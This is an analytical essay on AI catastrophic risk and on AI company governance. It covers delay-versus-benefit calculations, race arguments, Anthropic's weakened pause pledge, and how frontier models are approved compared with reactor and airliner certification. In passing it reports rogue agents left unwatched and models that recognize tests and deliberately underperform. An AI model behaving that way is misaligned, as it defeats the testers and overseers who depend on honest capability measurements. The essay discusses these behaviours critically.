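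In November Pinker signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which the Center for AI Safety organized and which accuses Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power". Yampolskiy, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 99.99%, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who is better known for wanting AI to go faster. Signatories clearly didn't have to predict catastrophe. But agreement among people with such different views is only weak evidence against Anthropic, because the statement also covers the company's lobbying and branding, and people may have signed for different reasons.

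Between these extremes are people who think a catastrophe is possible but unlikely. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, explained his worries the week before he joined Anthropic in 2025. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) places the dangers of AI on a spectrum by how capable models would have to be to cause them. Automated fraud would require models only a little better than those of the time, mass unemployment much better ones, and extinction better ones still. Carlini wants people who worry about different dangers to stop fighting each other and first agree that there is something to worry about.

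People who agree about conduct may still disagree about remedies. Newport wants companies to concentrate on useful products, while Häggström wants them to stop building ever more powerful systems. Deciding between them does require a forecast, because a ban would require giving up far more than a better-isolated test would.

### Marketing, distraction and prophecy

If the warnings are only marketing, developers may not believe what they say, and it would be unfair to judge them as though they did. Alexander (2026) answers this well in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, noting that leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before the industry existed. The warnings are also bad for business. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) points out that politicians have responded by calling for pauses,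 just as the companies need to grow quickly to justify their valuations.

Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agrees that the insiders are sincere but sees no reason for anyone else to believe them. That is a fair point about their forecasts, but it does not excuse developers who believe the danger is real. A man who thinks a gun may be loaded, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger has done something terrible even if the gun is empty.

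In *Dear AI Companies* (2026), Newport imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings they must stop at once, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. This leaves out many cases. For example, someone who puts the risk at 1% might reasonably continue after taking every worthwhile precaution, especially if stopping would only give the lead to someone worse. Newport would need to show that this is false, and his comparison with Ford does not. But he is right that a company should not use its fears to look responsible and then disown them when asked what it has done about them.

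The complaint about distraction is more serious. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that tobacco companies protected themselves by asking for more research, while AI companies do so by talking about the future. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a pause that none of them observed on new language models. European politicians were then working on a law about harms like discrimination and deepfakes. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's language about extinction, and a few months later she was pushing to weaken the law. The timing does not prove that the talk of extinction led to that push, and Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives had a secret plan. But politicians have limited time, and a speech about extinction that makes no specific request may well waste it.

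In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* (2026), Khlaaf accuses Anthropic of a similar mistake, saying that its safety policy has always focused on distant catastrophes at the expense of ordinary errors and misuse. Criminals have already used its chatbot, Claude, in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. But the same precaution often helps with both kinds of harm. Better monitoring would catch a thief today and might catch a misaligned agent later, so critics can ask for it without having to choose between protecting people now and protecting them in the future.

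A final objection is that these concerns are untestable. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who studies security risks from new technology, calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they all rest on critical assumptions that no one can test. The objection might seem to apply even more strongly to a critic who refuses to name any probability, since no event could ever prove them wrong.

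The criticism is about conduct, so this objection is weaker than it would be against a forecast. Investigators can find out whether a company isolated its tests, whether anyone was watching, and who could have stopped them, without waiting for a catastrophe. The *Los Angeles Times* itself blames the people who ran the rogue agents for encouraging their behavior and then no longer watching them. Critics should still say roughly how low the risk would have to be before they dropped the complaint. For the $10 billion precaution, that threshold was about 1 in 110,000, assuming the precaution worked.

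### How to state the concern

In a useful criticism, the critic names the practice, the standard it misses and the evidence that would change their mind. The signatories' claim that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" is weak by this measure because there is no agreed definition of a safe AI company. Their complaint about weakened pledges is much better. Mint reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. By contrast, a refinery manager who finds an intolerable risk has to deal with it whatever other refineries are doing. The criticism would be much weaker if Anthropic gave an independent body the power to stop it.

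People who are worried often inflate the odds, because 50% sounds more urgent than 2%. This is dishonest if they don't believe the higher number, and it lets the company rebut that number and ignore the practice being criticized. Exaggeration can also be dangerous. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) describes a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in April, who had said that AI would probably end the human race. Most people who hear such predictions never hurt anyone, but exaggerating isn't worth the risk that someone will.

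The absence of a catastrophe does not prove that a company acted safely. In 2019 Carlini went to a dinner at OpenAI to argue that its worries about an early model, GPT-2, were unreasonable. The model did no damage, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, because GPT-2 wasn't capable enough to hurt anyone. Even for capable models, a good record is weak evidence of safety. If each of 30 releases had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 74% chance that none of them did. The Manhattan Project's physicists tested the first bomb without igniting the atmosphere, but Häggström notes that their report on that risk, dated a year after the test, still called further work "highly desirable".

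And people tend to take a calm critic for a supporter. Coxon's praise of Anthropic is easy to misuse in this way.

| Mistake | Weak statement | Better statement |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating the odds | "AI will kill us all by 2030." | "I think the risk is a few percent and I could easily be wrong, but isolating these tests would be worth the cost even at 0.1%." |
| Treating survival as proof of safety | "People panicked about GPT-2 and nothing happened." | "GPT-2 was harmless because it was weak, so we need separate evidence about models that can break into computers." |
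| Treating calm as endorsement | "Even Coxon says Anthropic is the most responsible company." | "Coxon thinks Anthropic is more responsible than OpenAI, and that neither is responsible enough." |

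## The reasons developers give for going ahead

Critics who ignore developers' reasons for continuing haven't shown that the developers are acting badly. Developers most often argue that delay would lead to deaths and that a less careful rival would build the technology anyway. Even if both claims are true, critics can still fairly ask who agreed to take the risk.

### The cost of waiting

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He has personal reasons to be impatient. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

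If he is right, waiting will kill people. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is about 7.1 million in six weeks, the minimum length of the postponement Amodei announced in November. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a six-week delay in building it would put off that benefit by six weeks. The delay would then cost about 714,000 lives. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay breaks even if it cuts the probability of extinction by

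714,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.009 percentage points,

or about 1 in 11,000.

If the probability of extinction is 10%, six weeks of extra work on security and alignment would have to remove less than a thousandth of the risk to justify the delay, which seems achievable. If the probability is 0.01%, the work would have to remove about nine tenths of the risk, which is hardly possible. Delay therefore has to remove much more risk than spending $10 billion does to be worthwhile, and people who disagree about the risk may reasonably disagree about whether to wait.

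The estimate of a tenth is a guess. If clinical trials are what holds up new medicines, a six-week delay in training a model may delay the cures by less than six weeks. If only one company waits while its rivals carry on, both the loss to patients and the reduction in risk are much smaller.

If future generations count, a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify the delay. With the 10^16 future people in Bostrom's older estimate, the delay breaks even if it cuts the probability of extinction by 1 in 14 billion. By the same reasoning, a delay that slightly raised the risk, perhaps by giving a careless company the lead, would be a terrible mistake, even if it allowed more safety research.

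### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's new paper leaves future generations out and considers only the interests of people alive today. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette, preferring to compare it to risky heart surgery, because everyone now alive will die without it. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once, with probability x, or gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Building it lengthens the average life if

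(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

The 97% figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. He finds that the best delay is then usually at most a few years, and zero if the risk is already low. An early launch is also better if research is very slow, since waiting achieves little. He thinks the most useful time to pause may be after developers have finished a system but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself.

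His model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in today's population, compared with the actual number of about 62 million. At a 20% risk of extinction, another year of waiting is worthwhile in the basic model if research lowers the risk by about two percentage points. With the actual death rate, a reduction of about half a point would be enough.

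In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, others objected that living people also care about their children and about humanity's survival. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's narrow view all things considered, but that it was worth working out what follows from it. He also agreed that progress in ordinary longevity medicine would justify waiting longer for superintelligence. His paper makes no policy recommendation, though it lists 14 ways a pause could backfire. For example, chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.

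A pause also leaves existing models in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out a model in which a month's delay is worthwhile only if that month's research reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk existing systems pose during the month. Suppose, with invented figures, that the remaining risk from later development is 5% and a month of research would cut it by a fiftieth, or 0.1 percentage points. The lab should wait if existing systems carry a risk of 0.02 percentage points a month, but if they carry 0.2 points, it should go ahead, at least until it has made them safer.

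In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) weighed faster economic growth against a one-time chance of extinction. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. This supports the developers' case, but his next paper is much less favorable to them. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head.

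Spending may not remove the risk, so Jones multiplies three numbers to get a cautious first estimate. He assumes that raising safety spending by 1% would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its size, that the risk is 1%, and that a life is worth 180 times a person's yearly consumption:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

A country should then spend nearly 2% of its GDP on reducing the risk. In Jones's full model, the central estimate is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, and spending at least 1% is justified in most cases, even for people who care nothing about future generations. For the United States, 1% is about $290 billion a year. The main weakness is that nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, and Jones accepts that spending nothing is right if the risk is low and the research ineffective. But a developer who uses economics like this to justify building AI should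 also accept what it implies about safety spending.

### Would a rival build it anyway?

Anthropic calls its decision to develop AI "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its Claude models should behave. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others.

This argument can be right. Suppose a company adds half a percentage point to the industry's total risk. If it closed, its staff and customers would move to rivals, which might then add 0.4 points, so closing would remove only 0.1. If the company also makes its rivals more careful, and this lowers the total by 0.2 points, the world is safer with it. These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the company's success instead makes its rivals hurry, the world would be safer without it.

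The developers also helped create their rivals. Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and its success encouraged other companies to build large models. They may not have foreseen this, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who calls progress inevitable and then speeds it up.

Amodei's reason for going ahead is the "race to the top", in which responsible companies put pressure on the others to match them. The term does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

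There is some evidence for this. In September 2023, Anthropic published its scaling policy, a safety framework that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, some companies later added filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks. The other companies might have done some of this anyway, but the timing suggests that Anthropic had some influence.

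The evidence since then is less encouraging. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, but all four gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, pointed to this change in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Military work is not necessarily unsafe, but on this issue the leading companies moved closer to xAI and Mistral, which were already seeking defense contracts.

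Developers also argue that researchers need powerful models to learn how to make them safe. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment on the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right, but he now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If so, the argument supports studying existing models rather than hurrying to build stronger ones. It also doesn't explain why a company has to sell a model to study it. Anthropic says that commercial success pays for the research, which is true, but any profitable company could say the same about its products.

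### China

Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If China's government had powerful AI and nobody else did, it could dominate other countries and watch and control its own people. This would be very bad even if the AI worked as intended, so a democracy might reasonably accept some risk of an accident to prevent that outcome.

How much risk depends on how bad an accident would be, and on whether China would also stop. Suppose two countries each value winning the race at +100 and losing it at −100, and an agreed pause at 0. If anyone races, there is a 15% chance that everybody loses control of AI, which costs each country C. A country that races while the other pauses can expect

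0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × C,

which is less than zero if C is above about 567. Both countries should then prefer the pause, *provided the other keeps to it*. If one country expects the other to race regardless, pausing alone means accepting defeat, and under these assumptions it does not make the world any safer.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyzes a more elaborate model, also with a 15% risk. The leading country and the one behind each have a threshold for the harm from losing control, above which pausing is rational if the other side pauses too. The country behind may be tempted to carry on if it sees a chance to overtake a cautious leader. So the China argument is a serious reason not to stop alone for a long time, but a much weaker reason not to seek an agreement that each side can check, which Amodei himself favors.

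It also does little to rule out short delays. If Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, as Amodei thinks, a six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead. Most of the competitors that worry American companies are other American companies. By July 28, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter on slowing automated AI development, had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A signature does not commit a company to anything, but when the leaders of rival companies all ask for a way to slow down, it is harder to believe that their companies would never agree to do so.

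### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original scaling policy was a partial answer to these arguments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of danger. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that no longer made this promise unconditionally.

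Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected clear thresholds, but found that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. The research organization RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

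The main reason developers give is competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

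Anthropic's policy still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it at least matches them. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

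This argument has some merit. A company that stops alone does not remove the danger, and offering to stop if the others do is reasonable. It is also better to withdraw a promise openly than to keep it on paper and break it later. But in the most likely situation, when several companies are close together and some are careless, the new policy does not commit Anthropic to any delay. The company also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". A board member said the old policy had amounted to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but the purpose of such a commitment is to hold when the company most wants to abandon it.

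In November the signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement cited Anthropic's weakened pledges when they called it "not a safe AI company". Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had earlier said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The company had already answered similar criticism in September, after Coxon resigned, when a spokesperson told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That may well be true, but the company could still be unsafe if the rest of the industry's safeguards are poor.

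Amodei's November essay contains a better answer, though he may not have been responding to the signatories. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The postponed training run is some evidence of this, and it also shows that a company can slow down a little without waiting for others. But only Anthropic decides whether its condition for stopping has been met, and its investors have just paid $81.3 billion for shares that would lose much of their value if it stopped.

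A defender could also ask why the statement singles out Anthropic when three other companies got failing grades. One answer is that Anthropic, as Fortune noted, has long presented itself as the developer most concerned with safety. People who trust that description can fairly complain if the company fits it less well than before, even if it is still better than xAI.

### Who agreed to this?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the dangers of AI. In late 2025 he left to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He said at the time that he thought AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in this. He believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that the medical and economic benefits did not currently justify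 it. He thought the only viable excuse for building superintelligence was that somebody else would build it anyway.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic although he believed a wiser world would forbid what all the AI companies are doing. He argued that this did not mean Anthropic should shut down in the world as it is. Some of its rivals have said they would go ahead whatever anyone else did, so they would not stop if Anthropic did. He thought the world was probably better off with Anthropic in it, though he was less sure than he would have liked, and that a time might come when it should drop out of the race. He also planned to accept shares in the company and acknowledged that these could bias him.

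Anthropic says something similar about itself in its constitution, parts of which Carlsmith wrote. The company states that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that it takes full responsibility for its actions regardless. Few companies would put this in writing, but the admission doesn't excuse Anthropic's actions, and it still matters whether the company has a better choice.

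A bad situation excuses people only for what it forces them to do, and much less if they helped create it. If a field hospital has run out of anesthetic and a patient will die without an operation, nobody should blame the surgeon for operating. We would think differently if the surgeon had sold the anesthetic, had never asked for more, or operated with dirty hands because conditions were bad anyway.

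Anthropic does call for laws that would bind it along with its rivals. It has a weaker record on staying out of the race, because its founders helped to start it and then chose to enter it with a new company. The most useful test is that of dirty hands, which here means checking whether competition forced the developer to take the particular risk. Competition might force a developer to train a model this year that it would rather train in five years. It is hard to see how competition could force a developer to leave its tests connected to the internet if isolating them properly would take a week.

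None of this amounts to consent. Bostrom's patient weighs the odds and decides whether to have the operation, but a surgeon who operated without asking would be committing assault, even if the patient got better. AI would also affect many people, who have different amounts to gain. If it would add 20 years to everyone's life, then by Bostrom's formula building it is worthwhile for a person with five years left at any extinction risk up to 80%, but for someone with 60 years left only up to 25%. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

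Nobody could get 8 billion people to agree individually, and if everyone had a veto, no one could build a power station. Societies solve this by letting elected governments decide for their citizens, as Parliament and ministers did for Canvey Island. For AI this is only a partial solution, because voters in one country cannot consent for people in another. But a decision by several governments would be far better than a decision by a few executives. Mistral, defending its open-weight models to Axios, warned of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". This is a good point, although a company that publishes a model it cannot recall is also making a decision for everyone else.

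### Scientists who held back

Biologists have given up a promising technology at least twice, the first time for only a few months, although people sometimes say that no one ever does.

The moratorium that Paul Berg's committee requested on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted from July 1974 to February 1975. Researchers were strongly tempted to carry on, because the field was new and the first discoveries would make people famous. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments, which would have put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that live in the human gut, after colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

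The other case is mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, so it could spread and kill people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one unless new evidence showed it to be safe. They included Kate Adamala, a biologist who had been working towards a mirror cell and had given it up.

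These scientists gave up much less than an AI company would. A mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, without one. Berg's colleagues mostly worked at universities and relied on public grants, so the agencies that paid them could enforce the rules that followed. They also knew that the pause was meant to be short and that other scientists were pausing too. Genentech, usually regarded as the first company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, after the pause. AI developers already have customers, as well as investors and employees whose wealth depends on the next model, and governments want their own countries to win the AI race.

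The moratorium also did not stop the Soviet Union, which was secretly starting a large program at about the same time to use genetic engineering for biological weapons. Western scientists could not have prevented this by skipping their pause, and nobody now thinks they should have tried. But it shows that an agreement among researchers does not necessarily bind a rival state.

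## How AI companies decide that a model is safe enough

A developer with good reasons to keep competing still has to decide whether each new model is safe enough to use and sell. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers face the same question before they start up a reactor or deliver an airliner, but they aren't allowed to answer it themselves.

### Approving a reactor or an airliner

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States begins with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, such as a burst pipe, an earthquake or a complete loss of power. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations specify much of what the plant must withstand, so the company cannot pick only easy accidents. The company then writes a long safety analysis to show that the plant would remain safe in these events. British regulators call such a document a safety case, a structured argument,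 backed by evidence and open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

NRC engineers spend months or years looking for weaknesses in the analysis, and the company has to answer their questions. A separate expert committee, established by Congress, also reviews the application and publishes its opinion. The NRC grants or refuses a license only after these reviews. Inspectors then check that a new plant matches the documented design before the operator loads any fuel.

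An airliner goes through similar stages. Engineers list what each system does, work out what would happen if it failed, and classify the failures by severity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how often each class may occur. A catastrophic failure has to be rarer than 1 in a billion flight hours, while a "major" one, which makes the crew's work harder but should not seriously hurt anyone, has to be rarer than 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer then tests the aircraft on the ground and in the air, partly with the FAA's own pilots, and no airline can carry passengers in it until the FAA has certified the design.

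In both industries, the company does most of the safety assessment because it knows the design best, but it doesn't set the limit on acceptable risk and can't give itself permission to proceed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything in an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. This usually works well, but it failed badly with the 737 MAX.

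MCAS was the Boeing system that pushed the nose down in both crashes. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would react quickly, so they classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic". That classification raised the maximum allowed probability of the failure 10,000-fold and helped Boeing justify relying on a single sensor. After test flights, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and some of the FAA officials who should have known about the change did not. Boeing kept its assumption about pilots even after one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, according to a later congressional investigation.

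The employees who approved work for the FAA had a conflict of interest, since Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, according to the same investigation. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The regulator also made a serious mistake. After the first crash, the FAA calculated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later. An outside regulator therefore doesn't guarantee safety. But the FAA had the power to ground the MAX, and once it did, American airlines could not fly the aircraft for 20 months, regardless of the cost to Boeing.

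### How a frontier model is approved

An AI company usually starts by publishing a safety framework, its policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Staff test each new model against the thresholds, executives decide whether to go ahead, and the company publishes some of the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies and found large differences at every stage.

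OpenAI had two levels of threshold, High and Critical, and defined some thresholds quite precisely. One threshold for AI that improves itself was a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Test results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and can accept any remaining risk or even decide without the group. A committee of the board can reverse their decision. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still asking OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the group.

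Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough. They sent the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's mission. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic had a clearly described executive risk officer, though Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this person was supposed to make decisions or challenge them.

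Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils that might review a model. In 2025 the company replaced the names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". In 2026 the Future of Life Institute could not determine which body, if any, could stop a release against the executives' wishes. Google DeepMind also set no standard for how much misalignment risk it would accept, because it considered its misalignment thresholds exploratory.

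Meta starts with a disastrous outcome, such as an automated break-in at a company with excellent security, and works backwards to the abilities a model would need to cause it. This is more like a hazard analysis than most of its competitors' methods. xAI did some of this too, and its five-step description of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon was the best published example that Stelling and colleagues found. However, xAI's final framework, published in August 2025, omitted the specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded those thresholds.

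Z.ai has the highest grade of any Chinese company in the Future of Life Institute's index. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, when it was called Zhipu AI, it promised to publish a framework, but it still had none in July 2026. It mostly defers to the Chinese government, an approach the institute's reviewers called "complete passivity". This criticism is a little harsh, since China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, and most Western companies face nothing similar. But the assessment is largely about forbidden content, so someone still has to check for the dangers it doesn't cover.

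The leading companies use fairly similar tests. Testers ask a model difficult questions about viruses or give it hacking challenges. They may also run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the results give only a lower bound on what the model can do. A customer may later find a better prompt or connect the model to better tools, and a model that recognizes a test may deliberately do badly. Good testers therefore try hard to bring out the model's full ability, but five of the twelve frameworks did not explain how the company would do this.

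When companies test a model also matters. An aircraft cannot kill passengers until an airline starts flying it, but an AI model can do damage before release, during internal deployment, when the company's staff use it for their own work. Anthropic now reviews models before internal deployment as well as before release. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use instead of afterwards.

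No American law requires a company to get permission before it releases a model, although the government has sometimes intervened. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model, which the company had released days earlier. California can fine the largest developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. These fines are better than no penalty, but they also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

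### Why a capability threshold is not a risk limit

A capability threshold measures what a model can do, while the risk also depends on how many people try to misuse it and how often the safeguards stop them. Take the earlier weapons example, with one serious attempt a year and a 10% chance that a working weapon kills very many people. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a failing attacker a 2% chance of success. A model that reaches the threshold gets strong safeguards, which stop 95% of attackers. The risk is then

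1 × 5% × 2% × 10% = 1 in 10,000 a year.

A model that is half as helpful to attackers stays below the threshold and gets no special safeguards, so every attacker can use it. Its risk is

1 × 100% × 1% × 10% = 1 in 1,000 a year.

With these invented numbers, the model below the threshold is ten times as dangerous as the one above it. If ten times as many people started trying to build weapons, both risks would rise tenfold without any change in the models. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies made little or no commitment to watch for such changes.

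Thresholds are useful because a company can test a model's knowledge of viruses but has no good way to count terrorists, and because the company can decide in advance which results will trigger which precautions. Nuclear regulators also use a stand-in for risk, the core damage benchmark. But the NRC first decided how much risk of death it would accept, and it can check whether the benchmark is strict enough to meet that goal. AI companies have chosen their thresholds without publishing a goal for acceptable risk.

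None of the twelve companies stated a tolerable risk as a combination of probability and severity, but a few have defined the severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. These definitions give the size of an accident (N on an FN-curve) but not how often the company would tolerate it (F). By comparison, the British government's criterion for major industrial sites is that an accident causing 50 deaths should happen at most once in 5,000 years.

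A list of thresholds also covers only the dangers on the list. In a series published by MIRI, Collman and colleagues noted that Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments in early 2025 because nobody understood the danger well enough. Anthropic deserves credit for being open about this, but a poorly understood risk may still be large. Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk numerically, including a guess for whatever they have missed. Such a guess would be very unreliable, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, but publishing it would let other people see and challenge the company's assumptions.

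### Measuring against rivals

Some frameworks also let a company compare its model with competitors' models. Meta's 2025 threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, so a danger that another company's model already posed might not count. That year, Google DeepMind added a provision for considering how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Anthropic wrote that if a rival released a dangerous model without proper safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk, and the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

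The reasoning is sound for one company at a given time. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and attackers always choose the one with the weakest safeguards. Two companies would stop 99% of attackers, and the third would stop only 80%. All the attackers go to the third company, so the first two can weaken their safeguards to 80% without adding risk.

If the third company later wants to improve its safeguards to 99%, this will achieve nothing, since attackers can now go to either of the others. If it instead weakens them to 70%, by mistake or to save money, the other two can follow it down again. Even companies acting in good faith can therefore use marginal risk to justify each step towards weaker safeguards, but it gives none of them a reason to be the first to strengthen theirs.

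The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a good reason to hold every company to the same minimum standard, but it doesn't make the risk from weaker safeguards acceptable. Boeing could not have justified MCAS by showing that another manufacturer's aircraft was just as dangerous.

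### Grading the companies

Stelling and colleagues mostly work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria that SaferAI had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

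Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could have improved a great deal by copying the others. For example, G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, promised yearly outside audits, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills.

The companies scored worst on the questions that matter most for a comparison with other industries. Meta scored highest on defining a tolerable risk, with 22%, and most companies scored below 10%. None set a proper measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers may get past them. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and companies typically described research they hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

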